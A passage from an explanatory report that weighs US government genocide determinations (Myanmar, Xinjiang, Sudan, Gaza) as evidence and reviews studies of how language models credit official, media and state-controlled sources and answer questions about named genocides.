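The two positions could be reconciled if a government concluded that an event was genocide on a lower standard of proof than it wants courts to use when they hold states liable. Buchwald and Keith defend a lower standard for governments on similar grounds. But the department did not make that argument, and Waltz's reference to allied soldiers suggests that officials were thinking about future cases, including the one against Israel. A model asked for the current US position should report both the 2022 determination and the 2026 warning. It shouldn't infer from the warning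 that the US government now thinks the Rohingya did not suffer genocide, because the US government is not known to have said so.

Other governments' reactions also followed their interests fairly closely. Veja's *EUA reagem a decisão sobre genocídio em meio à ofensiva de Trump* reports that the European Union called the judgment historic and told Myanmar to comply, while China, which is close to Myanmar's rulers, worried about a possible abuse of jurisdiction. Myanmar's government called the ruling unfair because the judges were not unanimous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Myanmar dismisses the U.N. court’s ruling on its responsibility for Rohingya genocide* (2026). The split vote is a reason to be less than fully certain of the conclusion, but it doesn't show that the process was unfair, since Myanmar took part in the hearings and the court needs only a majority to decide.

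### Xinjiang: a determination without a test

When Pompeo announced the Xinjiang determination on his last full day in office, he said he had carefully examined the facts. But Bellinger's *China's Abuse of the Uighurs* (Council on Foreign Relations) notes that Pompeo published no detailed legal or factual justification. Pompeo said Chinese authorities had "made clear" that they were engaged in the forced assimilation and eventual erasure of a minority, but did not explain how. Forced assimilation alone does not meet the Genocide Convention's definition of genocide.

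The confirmation hearing for Pompeo's successor, Blinken, began the same day as the determination. Bellinger suggests that Pompeo may have wanted to press Blinken to take a position and make it harder for the new administration to improve relations with Beijing. Blinken agreed with the determination, both at his hearing and later. But Linda Thomas-Greenfield, Biden's nominee for ambassador to the UN, said at her hearing that the department was reviewing it because "all of the procedures were not followed".

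A month after the determination, Foreign Policy's *State Department Lawyers Concluded Insufficient Evidence To Prove Genocide In China* (2021) described doubts among the department's lawyers. In a Reuters investigation, *Pompeo rejected U.S. effort to declare 'genocide' in Myanmar*, Lewis and Pamuk (2021) cited four officials who said only that some department lawyers had objected that the criteria for genocide were not met. Both reports undermine the argument, which a model might otherwise make, that the determination deserves trust because government lawyers checked it, but neither shows that China did not commit genocide.

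Van Schaack thought the evidence supported the charge of genocide. She argued that torture and sexual violence could count as serious harm, and that conditions in the camps could count as conditions of life designed to destroy the group. Her argument rebuts the claim that genocide requires mass killing, but it does less to establish what Chinese officials intended.

The economist Jeffrey Sachs and William Schabas, a leading scholar of genocide law who had defended Myanmar before the ICJ in 2019, made the best-known case against the determination in April 2021. In *The Xinjiang Genocide Allegations Are Unjustified*, they accepted that there were credible charges of serious abuses but argued that the State Department had offered no proof of genocide. The department's annual human rights report used the word only in its preface and in the summary of the China chapter. Its only example of a killing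 was the death of a detainee, which the authorities attributed to natural causes. Sachs and Schabas added that China could plausibly have been trying to stop terrorism rather than destroy the Uyghurs, and that the Uyghur population had grown faster than the rest of Xinjiang's population between 2010 and 2018.

Their complaint about missing evidence is still valid, but some of the other arguments look weaker now. The population figures end in 2018, so they mostly describe the years before the sharp fall in births between 2017 and 2019. The ICJ has since held that a security aim can coexist with genocidal intent, and that destroying a group doesn't have to mean killing its members. But the court still requires genocidal intent to be the only reasonable inference, and the evidence in the Myanmar case included about 10,000 deaths. Nobody has produced evidence of killing on that scale in Xinjiang.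 A court would have to infer intent mainly from detention, family separation and birth prevention, and it isn't clear that the ICJ's majority would do so.

Later inquiries have not settled whether China committed genocide against the Uyghurs. In August 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that China's detention of Uyghurs and other Muslims might constitute crimes against humanity. It made no finding on genocide either way, which a model could misread as an acquittal. In December 2021 the Uyghur Tribunal, an unofficial panel in London chaired by the former war crimes prosecutor Geoffrey Nice, had found genocide on the basis of birth prevention alone. It found no evidence of mass killing. The tribunal heard witnesses in public and published its reasons, but a Uyghur advocacy group had asked for the inquiry. China refused to take part, so nobody contested the evidence as Myanmar did in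 The Hague.

The State Department has kept its position under both parties, accusing China of genocide in all five of its annual reports covering 2020 to 2024. In August 2026 Townhall, a conservative US outlet, asked whether the department had concluded that China was still committing genocide in 2026. A spokesperson replied on 1 September that the United States had "determined the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] is committing genocide and crimes against humanity".

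The reply confirms that the department has not withdrawn the charge, but it cites no evidence and doesn't show that anyone newly investigated conditions in 2026. Agreement between the Trump and Biden administrations makes it less likely that the charge was only Pompeo's parting gesture. But withdrawing it would have hurt either party politically, since critics would have accused the government of excusing China. The five annual reports and the one-sentence email therefore add little to the 2021 determination.

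### Sudan: later findings about later crimes

Blinken gave more specific grounds for the Sudan determination of January 2025. He said the RSF and allied militias had systematically murdered men and boys, including infants, on an ethnic basis. He said they had also raped women and girls from certain ethnic groups, attacked civilians trying to escape, and kept supplies from those who stayed. He did not name the groups, though the best-known attacks were those in 2023 on the Masalit, a non-Arab people in West Darfur.

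In December 2023 Blinken determined that the RSF was responsible for crimes against humanity and ethnic cleansing, and that both the RSF and the army had committed war crimes. He waited another thirteen months before accusing the RSF of genocide, which suggests some care about the distinction. When he did, he also announced sanctions on RSF-linked companies in the United Arab Emirates, a US partner that UN experts and others have accused of arming the RSF. The Emirates deny this. A designation is slightly better evidence when it embarrasses a partner than when it only hurts an enemy, but Blinken did not accuse the Emirates of complicity, which would have damaged relations with them far more.

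UN investigators were slower to use the word "genocide". Their fact-finding mission on Sudan reported in September 2025 that the Rapid Support Forces (RSF) had committed crimes against humanity during their siege of El Fasher, a city in North Darfur. The RSF captured the city the following month. In February 2026 the mission concluded that the killings, sexual violence and deprivation there bore the hallmarks of genocide against the Zaghawa and the Fur.

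This finding resembles Srebrenica's place in the Bosnian record. UN investigators considered the RSF's crimes in El Fasher genocidal, but the RSF committed them nine months after Blinken's statement accusing it, and mainly against groups other than the Masalit. The 2026 report is therefore strong evidence about El Fasher but only indirect evidence about what the RSF intended in West Darfur. A model that cites the report as confirmation of the 2025 determination should give the dates.

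The current administration has not publicly reversed the determination. At his confirmation hearing in January 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the RSF's conduct a real genocide and criticised the Emirates for supporting the group. His department has since worked with the Emirates on proposals for a truce. An administration can keep an accusation on record while cooperating with the accused group's alleged supplier, so a model can't judge from later policy how strongly officials believe a designation.

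No court has ruled on the charge. Sudan sued the Emirates at the ICJ for complicity in genocide, but the Emirates, like China, had joined the Genocide Convention with a reservation against the court's jurisdiction. The court therefore removed the case from its list in May 2025 without considering whether genocide had taken place.

### The designation that Pompeo did not make

The case for a US determination of genocide against the Rohingya was strong by January 2021, when Pompeo made one against China. Lewis and Pamuk interviewed 18 current and former officials about why he did not make one for Myanmar. Many spoke anonymously, and some had lost the argument inside the department, but the officials' accounts show that a Secretary's public statements can reveal little about the advice behind them.

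The department first considered the question in 2018. Its legal office advised that "crimes against humanity" was a sound description but had not yet reached a conclusion on genocide, while other officials thought the refugee interviews already justified the term "genocide". In August, *Politico* published details of a leaked draft. Pompeo took this as an attempt to force him into a decision, and the process stopped. The following month, the department posted the results of its refugee interviews on an obscure part of its website, without a press release.

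In 2020, as Pompeo's staff prepared the case against China, some officials urged him to look at Myanmar again. By then, two Myanmar army deserters had testified that they were ordered to massacre Rohingya, and the legal office now supported a genocide determination. The bureau for East Asia objected that the accusation could provoke a coup and push Myanmar towards China. Pompeo made no determination, and the generals still seized power less than two weeks after he left office.

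In the same month, Pompeo accused China of genocide over the objections of some of his lawyers and declined to accuse Myanmar, although his lawyers thought the charge justified. Eric Schwartz, the president of Refugees International, told the Associated Press that he was "baffled" by the difference. A model that relied on US determinations in February 2021 would have been more confident of genocide in Xinjiang than in Myanmar. Nearly six years later, the ICJ has found genocide in Myanmar, and the charge against China is still untested.

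The episode also counts against the view that determinations are purely political. The department's lawyers changed their advice on Myanmar when they received stronger evidence of intent, as impartial experts should. Their assessment was informative, but the public did not learn of it until Lewis and Pamuk reported it in March 2021. Until then, the public had only Pompeo's silence, which gave the opposite impression.

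### Silence about allies

None of the eight determinations in the table is against a US ally. Two earlier cases suggest that this is not a coincidence. In March 1971 Archer Blood, the US consul general in Dhaka, cabled Washington that Pakistan's army was committing "selective genocide" in what is now Bangladesh. President Richard Nixon was using Pakistan as a secret channel to China and made no public accusation. In 1982 the Reagan administration supported Guatemala's military government while the Guatemalan army massacred Maya villagers. A UN-backed truth commission found in 1999 that the state had committed acts of genocide. A Guatemalan court convicted the former ruler, Efraín Ríos Montt, of genocide in 2013, but the country's Constitutional Court annulled the verdict within days.

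Buchwald and Keith found signs that officials had discussed genocide internally in both cases. They also describe cases in which the government stayed silent for reasons other than friendship with the accused. In 1972 Nixon reacted to the mass killing of Hutu in Burundi with a private handwritten note attacking the State Department's passivity as "one of the most cynical, callous reactions of a great government". Around 2012 the department investigated atrocities in two southern regions of Sudan, whose government it had already accused of genocide in Darfur, but it never issued a determination.

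Gaza is the most important current case. The United States has rejected the accusation of genocide. Biden said in May 2024 that what was happening there was not genocide, and the Trump administration also sides with Israel. In September 2025 a UN commission of inquiry concluded that Israel had committed four of the five acts listed in the Genocide Convention, with genocidal intent. Israel called the finding a politically motivated fabrication and says its campaign was directed against Hamas after the attacks of 7 October 2023.

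The US denial is weak evidence that Israel has not committed genocide. The United States is Israel's main arms supplier, and admitting that genocide had occurred would raise questions about US responsibility. Officials would very probably have denied the charge whether or not it was true, so the denial has a likelihood ratio close to 1. The same reasoning applies when other governments that supply weapons say little, and when Israel's long-standing opponents accuse it of genocide.

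The commission's conclusion deserves more weight because readers can check its published evidence and reasoning. It isn't decisive, because Israel did not cooperate and the ICJ would give the commission's legal conclusions no probative value if it treated them as it treated third parties' conclusions about Myanmar. Navi Pillay, who chaired the commission, also sat in the Myanmar case as the judge appointed by The Gambia and voted with the majority. Her two roles are one reason not to count the commission and the Myanmar ruling as completely separate endorsements of the same approach to intent. But the ruling did not depend on her vote, since eight other judges agreed.

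No judgment on Gaza is likely before 2029. The Mail & Guardian reports that South Africa's next written submission is due in November 2027 and Israel's reply in May 2029. Until the court rules, a model has to assess the evidence itself or report that the question is open, and it can infer almost nothing from the absence of a US determination.

### What eight cases can show

Five of the eight events have led to full trials that ruled on genocide: those in Bosnia, Rwanda, Iraq, the areas held by ISIS, and Myanmar. If Bosnia counts as a miss because the only genocide the ICJ found there happened after the determination, four of the five determinations were right. With only five cases, the 95 percent confidence interval for the long-run success rate runs from about 28 to 99 percent. That interval assumes the five cases are typical, which they probably aren't. The ISIS case is unusually clear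 because the group published its intentions, and in Rwanda the killing was so open that the main doubt was whether the US government would admit it.

Agreement with courts can also understate how often designations are correct. Suppose a government designates 100 events, 80 of which are genocides. Suppose also that courts never find genocide wrongly, but have enough evidence to find it in only half of the 80. They would then confirm only 40 designations. A model that counted the other 60 as errors would put the government's accuracy at 40%, when it is 80%. This problem affects Darfur and Xinjiang, where a missing judgment could be due to a strict standard, an absent defendant or a lack of jurisdiction.

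Courts can also wrongly find genocide. The ICJ voted nine to six, so even the strongest entry in the table measures agreement with only a majority of the judges. If the dissenters were right about the evidence, Blinken and the court both made that mistake.

A more basic limitation is that the table contains only events that the United States designated. Estimating a likelihood ratio also requires knowing how many genocides the United States did not designate and how many other mass atrocities it correctly declined to call genocide. Suppose there were 40 mass atrocities in a period, 8 of them genocides, and the United States designated 5 of the 8 and 2 of the other 32. It would have designated 63 percent of the genocides and 6 percent of the rest, a ratio of 10. If historians later decided that two of the five designated genocides weren't genocide after all, the rates would become 3 in 6 and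 4 in 34, and the ratio would fall to about 4.

Either figure would make a US determination useful evidence, but the second would make it much weaker, and the two figures differ by only two disputed cases. The real record contains at least that many, since scholars and courts still disagree about Bosnia in 1992 and Darfur. For now, a model can reasonably treat a US determination as moderate evidence of genocide, giving it more weight when the department has published its facts and less when the department's own lawyers reportedly objected. The record doesn't support a precise ratio, and there is no comparable record of trials from which to estimate one for parliaments.

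## Whether models give government statements extra credence

Even if a US genocide determination deserves moderate weight, a language model could give it far more or far less. No known study measures how much weight models give to such designations, but several research teams have run related tests, changing the named source of a claim to see whether the model's answer changes. Many models favour official sources, but other influences can easily outweigh that preference.

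### A civil registry against a stranger

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) reports the most direct test. The researchers used 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They gave each model two tables about the same subject, such as a person, building or event, that differed in only one detail. For example, one table gave Sarah Kim's date of birth as 15 October 1986 and the other as 14 August 1987, and the model had to choose a date.

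The researchers invented all 373 subjects, including Sarah Kim, so no model could have learned the right answer in training. They changed one detail at a time to make 7,440 conflicting pairs, and checked by hand that the changes were plausible. They also invented the sources, which were government offices such as the "Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights", local newspapers, named individuals, and social media users such as @GrantedMortal7505. The reputation of a real newspaper or ministry could have affected the models' answers.

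Their source preference metric compares a model's answers with and without named sources:

*source preference = probability of an answer with sources named − probability of the same answer without them*

A positive value means that naming the sources made that answer more likely. The subtraction removes any bias the model already had, such as assigning a higher probability to 1986 than to 1987.

Many models also favour a table because it comes first or because it comes second, so the researchers showed every pair in both orders. In an invented example, a model favours the first table. When the registry's table comes first, the model gives the registry's date a probability of 60 percent without sources and 75 percent with them, a gain of 15 points. When that table comes second, the probabilities are 40 and 50 percent, a gain of 10 points. The model's source preference for the registry is the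 average of the two gains, 12.5 points.

This number measures a change in percentage points, not a likelihood ratio. A 10-point rise from 40 to 50 percent multiplies the odds by 1.5, while a 10-point rise from 85 to 95 percent multiplies them by more than 3.

All 13 models favoured a claim with any named source over one marked "No source available". When both claims had sources, the overall ranking put government first, newspapers second, and individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 models ranked governments and newspapers above individuals and social media users, and the overall ranking stayed the same when the researchers reworded the instructions. But the advantage of a government source can be small. In Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models, it was about 30 points against an unsourced claim but only about 3 against a social media user.

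It is reasonable to trust a civil registry over a stranger about a date of birth, because registries record births. The researchers matched the government office to the subject, which gave the official source an advantage. The US State Department has no comparable register of what Myanmar's generals intended. The experiment is therefore evidence that models favour official sources on matters officials administer, but weaker evidence that they favour a government's judgement of a crime abroad.

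The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media users with more followers. When the researchers relabelled the circulation figures as article ID numbers, the preference disappeared, so the models weren't just responding to big numbers. By analogy, a model might give more weight to a designation by the United States than to one by Lithuania, even if both governments relied on the same evidence. This is a guess, since the experiment didn't compare governments with each other.

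In another version of the experiment, the models could choose "Can't be answered", a sensible choice when two equally plausible tables disagree. Seven of the 13 models gave that option less than 4 percent probability on average when the sources were named. In Qwen2.5-32B, one of the more cautious models, naming the sources reduced the probability of abstaining from 59 to 46 percent. Eleven models still produced the same ranking of sources. A model with this tendency might side with either the US or Chinese government when the two disagree, even though it should say the question is open. But the models in this experiment had to pick from a list without reasoning first, and might be more cautious in an ordinary conversation.

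### Repetition can reverse the ranking

Schuster and colleagues next tested whether social media users could beat a government source by outnumbering it.

| What supported the social media answer, against one government table | Average change in source preference | Which answer the models favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different users | 33.9 points | Social media |
| One table naming both users | 6.2 points | Government |
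| The same user's table, shown twice | 30.0 points | Social media |

Showing the same user's table twice had nearly the same effect as adding a second user, and naming two users above a single table had little effect. The models responded mostly to the repeated text and much less to the number of people behind it, even though a second witness should count for more than a second copy of the first witness's statement.

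This matters for designations because news outlets repeat them. Suppose a user asks whether the RSF committed genocide in West Darfur, and a search returns Blinken's statement, eight news stories about it and one UN report with a narrower conclusion. Nine of the ten results then contain the same accusation from one government. If the repetition effect carries over, the model will give the designation too much weight and the UN report too little.

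Repetition can also work against a government, as it did against the official source in the experiment. A model could likewise favor ten websites that copy another government's denial over a single State Department page. However, the experiment used identical tables, and the effect may be weaker for rephrased text, which is more typical of journalism.

When the researchers told the models to assess each source's credibility and not to let repetition alone influence them, the effect of repetition shrank, but only the largest Llama model returned to its original ranking. Extra training worked better. Combined with a reminder to consider credibility, it reduced the effect in Gemma-3-4B by up to 79 percent while keeping at least 72.5 percent of the model's original source preferences.

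A search tool could also combine pages that report the same statement into one entry and list the outlets beside it. The models' response to the single table with two names suggests this might help. But Schuster and colleagues warn that real web pages are harder to deduplicate than their tables, and that a tool should consider the sources before combining pages. If two teams of investigators reached the same conclusion separately, combining their reports would hide useful evidence.

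### Real outlets and real nationalities

Tests with invented sources show what a model associates with governments or newspapers in general, but a user's question about Xinjiang will involve real ones. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models from six providers with the names of real news outlets, academic journals and online shops. It calls the models' preferences among sources "latent" because they can influence a model's choices without the user asking about sources.

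The researchers measured the preferences in two ways. In the direct test, they asked a model which of two outlets had higher journalistic standards. In the indirect test, they gave it two articles with equivalent content, each labeled with an outlet's name, and asked which it would publish. They varied the names and the order, so a model that judged only the content would have chosen each outlet about half the time.

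Most of the larger models were far from that even split. Across a set of mainly American outlets, the share of comparisons each outlet won had a standard deviation of 29 percentage points in the direct test and 18 in the indirect one for GPT-4.1-Mini, compared with 7 and 11 for the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B. Models with strong preferences tended to rank the outlets similarly.

The gap between the two tests is a reason not to rely on a model's stated trust in a source. Schuster and colleagues saw a similar gap when they asked models directly which invented source was more credible. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the models' stated preference was stronger than the one they had shown when choosing between tables, and in another 38 it reversed a clear preference. A model may therefore rely on the State Department's claims even if its answers express scepticism about the department.

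Khan and colleagues also tested models on real coverage of 3,855 news events, using one article per event from each of a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Most of the larger models favoured the left-leaning and centrist outlets, and showing the outlets' names substantially affected which article a model chose. When the researchers swapped the names, the choices tended to follow them, so a right-leaning article did better under a centrist outlet's name. Telling the models to ignore their preconceptions did little to reduce the preference and sometimes increased it.

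The study provides little evidence about official sources. Its international outlets included China's state news agency, Xinhua, and the Communist Party's *People's Daily*, but the researchers grouped outlets by region and tested no ministries, parliaments or courts. The findings matter here mainly because models often encounter designations through the press. If a model favours an outlet that writes "the Uyghur genocide" over one that writes "what the US calls genocide", the label could enter its answer because of the outlet's reputation, even if the model gives the US government no extra credence.

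Later training can change these preferences considerably. Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek each produced a chat model from the same base version of Llama 3.1. In the indirect test with the mainly American outlets, the standard deviation was 19 points for Meta's model and 4 for DeepSeek's. A finding about one model may therefore not apply even to another built from the same base.

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, tested claims closer to the kind at issue here. They asked four models how far they agreed with 4,800 statements on 24 subjects, including Taiwan's sovereignty and the wars in Ukraine and Gaza. Each model rated every statement under ten conditions, for a total of 192,000 ratings. They gave no author in one condition, and in others they attributed the statement to "a person from China" or "a person from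 the USA".

The models' average agreement with statements was above 90 percent when no author was named. All four models agreed less when the same statements were attributed to "a person from China". On international politics, agreement fell by about 24 percent in DeepSeek's model, 14 percent in Grok 2 and 3 percent in OpenAI's o3-mini. The fall in Mistral's model was not statistically significant. On Gaza, however, the DeepSeek and Mistral models agreed slightly more with statements attributed to Chinese authors and slightly less with those attributed to Americans, with differences below 2 percent.

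One example suggests that a general distrust of Chinese speakers does not fully explain the results. DeepSeek's model gave a statement supporting Taiwan's independence an agreement score of 85 percent when it was attributed to "a person", and zero when it was attributed to "a person from China". The model's explanation for the zero was that a Chinese person should support the One-China principle, Beijing's position that Taiwan is part of China.

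If a model treated designations this way, it would give less credence to a government's accusation against an ally than to one against a rival, although accusations against allies are usually better evidence. But this was one example from one model, and the supposed authors were private individuals. The example still shows that naming a source can lower a claim's credibility as well as raise it, so a model might discount a US designation because it is American.

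### The appeal of a described method

Powell's department published its Darfur survey, whereas Pompeo gave few reasons for his Xinjiang determination. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) tested whether how much evidence or reasoning a source gives affects how much a model relies on it.

Researchers gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a number, such as the share of customers a company had kept. In the most informative condition, one source disagreed with all the others. That source either stated only a figure or also described a plausible method, with valid statistics, impossible statistics or no statistics.

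| How the dissenting source supported its figure | Claude Opus 4.5 chose it as most credible | GPT-5.4 chose it as most credible |
|---|---|---|
| Figure alone | 23% | 36% |
| Plausible method, no statistics | 97% | 97% |
| Plausible method, valid statistics | 99% | 100% |
| Plausible method, impossible statistics | 84% | 98% |

The models could often find the errors when they reviewed the claim alone. In the customer example, Claude Opus 4.5 identified an impossibly narrow confidence interval every time. But in the group chat, the models often relied on the faulty claim. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that an interval around an estimate of 49 percent looked unrealistically precise, but still settled on 52 to 55 percent, although the other sources averaged about 82 percent.

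A model may give a designation extra credence because it describes a method, without checking whether the work supports the conclusion. An official could mention satellite images, refugee interviews and months of legal review, none of which shows what the perpetrators intended. An accused government could benefit in the same way from a denial full of population statistics. These are inferences from disputes over business and health figures, but the evidence comes from newer models than the ones Schuster and colleagues tested.

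Pradhan and Goley also gave the models a checklist of the exact statistical errors to look for. On a scale from 0 (following the other sources) to 1 (following the dissenter), the checklist reduced Claude Opus 4.5's reliance on impossible statistics by 0.39 and on valid ones by 0.18. The researchers call such results blanket scepticism. That seems slightly harsh for this model, since its reliance on impossible statistics fell by more than twice as much, but the checklist still made it less willing to use valid ones.

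### State media in the training text

Training text can influence a model before anyone asks it a question, unlike a source named in a prompt, which affects one answer. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) presents six studies of how governments that control the media may affect models through training text. Five of the studies focus on China, whose Communist Party sends newspapers scripted articles to print.

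The first study searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web pages for training models. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent, shared long passages with scripted articles or a state-backed news app. That was about 41 times the number of pages from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents mentioning political leaders or institutions, the share was 3 to 24 percent, depending on the keyword.

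AI companies might filter out such material, so the second study tested commercial models for signs that they had learned it. The researchers gave the models the first half of phrases typical of state media, and the models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of them nearly word for word. That was at least as high as the rate for common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web.

In the third study, researchers tested for a causal effect by training separate copies of Llama 2 13B, a model with little Chinese in its original training, on scripted news, other state-controlled news or general Chinese web pages. They then asked 144 questions about China's leaders, institutions and political system. Almost 80 percent of the time, the copy trained on only 6,400 scripted articles gave an answer in Chinese that was more favourable to China's government than the original model's.

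Scripted news, other state-controlled news and general web pages all had some effect, but scripted news had the largest. When the researchers asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the original model and the copy trained on 64,000 general web pages both answered yes. The copy trained on the same number of scripted articles answered that China was a democratic country. The comparison with other state-controlled news makes it less likely that the change came simply from training on more Chinese text.

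The size of the effect is harder to generalize to commercial models. The Llama model was trained on the scripted articles late in its training, and later material tends to influence models more strongly. A commercial model's training data would mix these articles with far more text from other sources.

The fourth and fifth studies compared answers to the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants judged translated pairs of GPT-3.5's answers without knowing each answer's original language. They picked the originally Chinese answer as more favourable to China 75 percent of the time, but the result was close to chance for questions about other subjects. The researchers found the same tendency in other models and with questions that real users had asked.

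The sixth study audited four commercial models on 37 countries, each home to at least 70 percent of the world's speakers of its national language. Each country's own media therefore probably produced much of the training text in its language. The researchers asked the models about each country's politics in English and in the national language. The less media freedom a country had, the more the answers in its own language tended to favour those in power. In Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the researchers report the same pattern for GPT-5.5 in 38 countries.

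The audit shows a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways. The training experiment supports a causal explanation, but only for China and a small model. Together they are good evidence that state control affects models' answers, though they don't show how much of the difference it explains. The researchers found no evidence that governments had so far deliberately tried to influence AI models.

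An accused government's denials could gain credence in the same way. A state that controls its media can have hundreds of outlets print the same denial, while censors remove reports that contradict it. State media usually don't charge readers, so their articles are easy to collect for training. The text also often spreads without its source. Only 12 percent of the matching documents in CulturaX came from a known government or news website, so a model could learn a foreign ministry's wording from a page with no mention of the ministry.

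An accused state's denial would probably have the most influence on answers in that state's own language. Even with an American company's model, a user who asked about Xinjiang in Chinese might get an answer closer to Beijing's position than if they had asked in English. The 37-country audit included Turkish and Ukrainian, but its questions covered each country's politics and leaders, so it doesn't show whether answers about the killings of Armenians in 1915 or the Holodomor also differ by language.

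Accusations could spread by this route too. Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it publishes a lot of consistently worded text in a language that is used mostly in one country and is rare in training data. Official Ukrainian texts about the Holodomor may fit that description better than a State Department press release in English, which competes with far more text from other sources.

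### What changes when the claim is genocide

Applying these results to a designation requires several further assumptions. A date of birth has one correct value, and the models in the main experiment knew nothing else about Sarah Kim. A model asked about the Rohingya may have learned about burned villages, refugee testimony and Myanmar's defence, and may be able to find the ICJ's judgment. The name of a government could then matter much less, though it could matter more in a less documented conflict, where a designation might be one of the few statements the model can find.

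A model's choice between articles may not show how it judges their claims. A model could prefer a Reuters article to a blog post and still attribute the accusation of genocide that both report, rather than state it as fact. A model that speaks well of China's political system might also describe the detention of Uyghurs accurately. Developers also train their models to be cautious about contested political subjects, which could weaken a preference between sources that is clear when the subject is birth dates or customer figures.

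The source preference metric would also need to be adapted to distinguish giving a designation credence from merely reporting it. In the experiment, a model either chose the registry's date or didn't, but in an ordinary conversation it could attribute a designation to the government that made it without rating genocide as any more likely than before.

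## What models have said about named cases

An audit of real cases can show what a chatbot writes about the Holodomor or Gaza, but not why. A model's training text on the Holodomor includes parliamentary votes, historians' arguments, survivors' accounts and Russian denials, and a bare "yes, it was genocide" doesn't show which of these influenced the answer. None of the audits below tested whether adding or removing a designation changed the answer, so they are only indirect evidence of how designations affect answers. Most also tested models from 2024 and 2025, which developers have since replaced.

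### Four atrocities and a required "yes" or "no"

*From prosthetic memory to prosthetic denial* (Ulloa, Zucker and colleagues, 2025) reports a November 2024 test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B, Mixtral 8x22B and Gemini 1.5 Pro on the Holodomor, the Holocaust, the Rwandan genocide and the Khmer Rouge's crimes in Cambodia. Experts wrote nine questions on each case, based on deniers' claims, and fixed the correct answers in advance. The models had to answer "yes" or "no" and justify the answer. The researchers asked each question in English and in Ukrainian, German, French or Khmer, depending on the case. Two questions also had a second Khmer version, which brought the total to 370 prompts across the five models.

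The models gave 37 wrong answers, or 10 percent.

| Atrocity | Answers | Wrong answers | Wrong answers on whether "genocide" is the right word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holodomor | 90 | 2 | 0 of 10 |
| Holocaust | 90 | 5 | 2 of 10 |
| Rwanda | 90 | 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Cambodia | 100 | 20 | At least 2 of 10 |

The researchers repeated the audit in March 2025 and got the same yes-or-no answers 96 percent of the time, so little of the pattern is due to chance.

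In all ten answers on the Holodomor, the models agreed that "genocide" accurately describes the famine, although historians are divided on that question. The answer key also listed "yes" as correct, so a model that answered "no" because scholars disagree about Stalin's intent would have received the same mark as one that denied the famine altogether. The format did not allow "historians disagree" as an answer. When they had to choose, these models gave the same answer as the parliaments, but this doesn't show that the parliaments' votes influenced them, since Conquest's book or an encyclopedia article could have led to the same answer.

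The justifications might have shown whether the models used recognitions as evidence. A model that wrote "yes, because more than thirty countries recognise it" would plainly be doing so. However, the researchers analysed justifications only for wrong answers, which excluded all ten on this question.

Gemini made both errors on the Holodomor. In one case, it was asked in Ukrainian whether the famine had affected Ukraine in the same way as other Soviet republics. It answered "yes" and then explained why Ukraine's situation was unique. A yes-or-no label captures little of such an answer.

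The models did worst on a question about a court's exact finding. The UN tribunal for Rwanda convicted Théoneste Bagosora, an army colonel whom many consider the genocide's mastermind, of genocide and crimes against humanity, but not of conspiracy to commit genocide. Only GPT-4o in English and Claude in French answered correctly. People who deny that anyone planned the genocide cite the lack of a conspiracy conviction. A model that confuses the charges against Bagosora could also misstate whom a designation accuses.

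### When nobody has declared a genocide

In 1996 and 1997, Rwanda's Tutsi-led army and its Congolese allies killed large numbers of Hutu refugees in eastern Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of Congo. Ulloa and colleagues asked five models in two languages whether Tutsis had committed genocide against Hutus there, and treated "no" as the correct answer. Most answers were also "no", on the grounds either that no international authority had declared the killings genocide or that they did not meet the legal criteria. The paper reports six such answers out of eight, although there should be ten answers in total.

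A user can check the claim about legal criteria by asking which criterion the killings failed to meet. The claim about international authorities may accurately report what institutions have said, but a model that gives it as the reason for answering "no" is using their silence as evidence about the killings. Their silence supports that answer only if some authority would probably have spoken had the killings been genocide.

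The most important authorities couldn't have ruled on this case. The UN tribunal for Rwanda had jurisdiction only over crimes committed in 1994, and the International Criminal Court can't try crimes from before July 2002. As with Xinjiang, their lack of a finding is therefore no evidence about what happened. The US and British governments' silence is only slightly more informative, since both were on good terms with Rwanda's new government.

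The United Nations' 2010 "mapping report" on crimes in Congo said that the attacks on Hutu refugees could amount to genocide if a competent court found the facts proven. The report also gave reasons for doubt, including that the same forces had allowed many refugees to return to Rwanda. An answer that said only "no authority has declared it" would have left out a serious, unresolved allegation.

Llama came closest to treating the question as open. Its English answer was that Tutsi forces had been involved in violence against Hutus, but that the extent and nature of the atrocities were debated. Its French answer was that the massacres could be described as genocide, though this was controversial. Ulloa and colleagues write that these responses "are not inaccurate", but the audit's totals add up only if both count as errors. The scoring therefore favoured the more certain answers, even though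 the researchers warn against false certainty.

No international court has found that the Holodomor was genocide either, yet every model answered "yes". One difference is that dozens of parliaments had recognised the Holodomor as genocide, while hardly any official body had used the word for the killings in Zaire. Models would produce this pattern if they relied on designations or if they repeated the most common description of each event in their training text, and the audit cannot show which they did.

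### The same question in another language

Two models that accepted "genocide" for the Holocaust in English rejected it in German. Mixtral's answer cited a difference between German terms. Ulloa and colleagues suggest that German speakers use the general word less often for the Holocaust because it doesn't convey how exceptional the crime was. Llama's answer cited the dates in the question, which were 1930–1950 instead of 1933–1945. Neither reason amounts to Holocaust denial, but an audit that only counts whether models accept the label will record both answers as though they disputed the event.

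The errors in Khmer were more serious. Khmer prompts produced 18 of the 20 wrong answers on Cambodia. Mixtral mostly failed to understand the Khmer prompts, and answered "Angkor Wat" to one question about who was responsible for the genocide. Llama blamed the genocide on the Vietnamese, whom the Khmer Rouge had persecuted, and used a Khmer slur for them.

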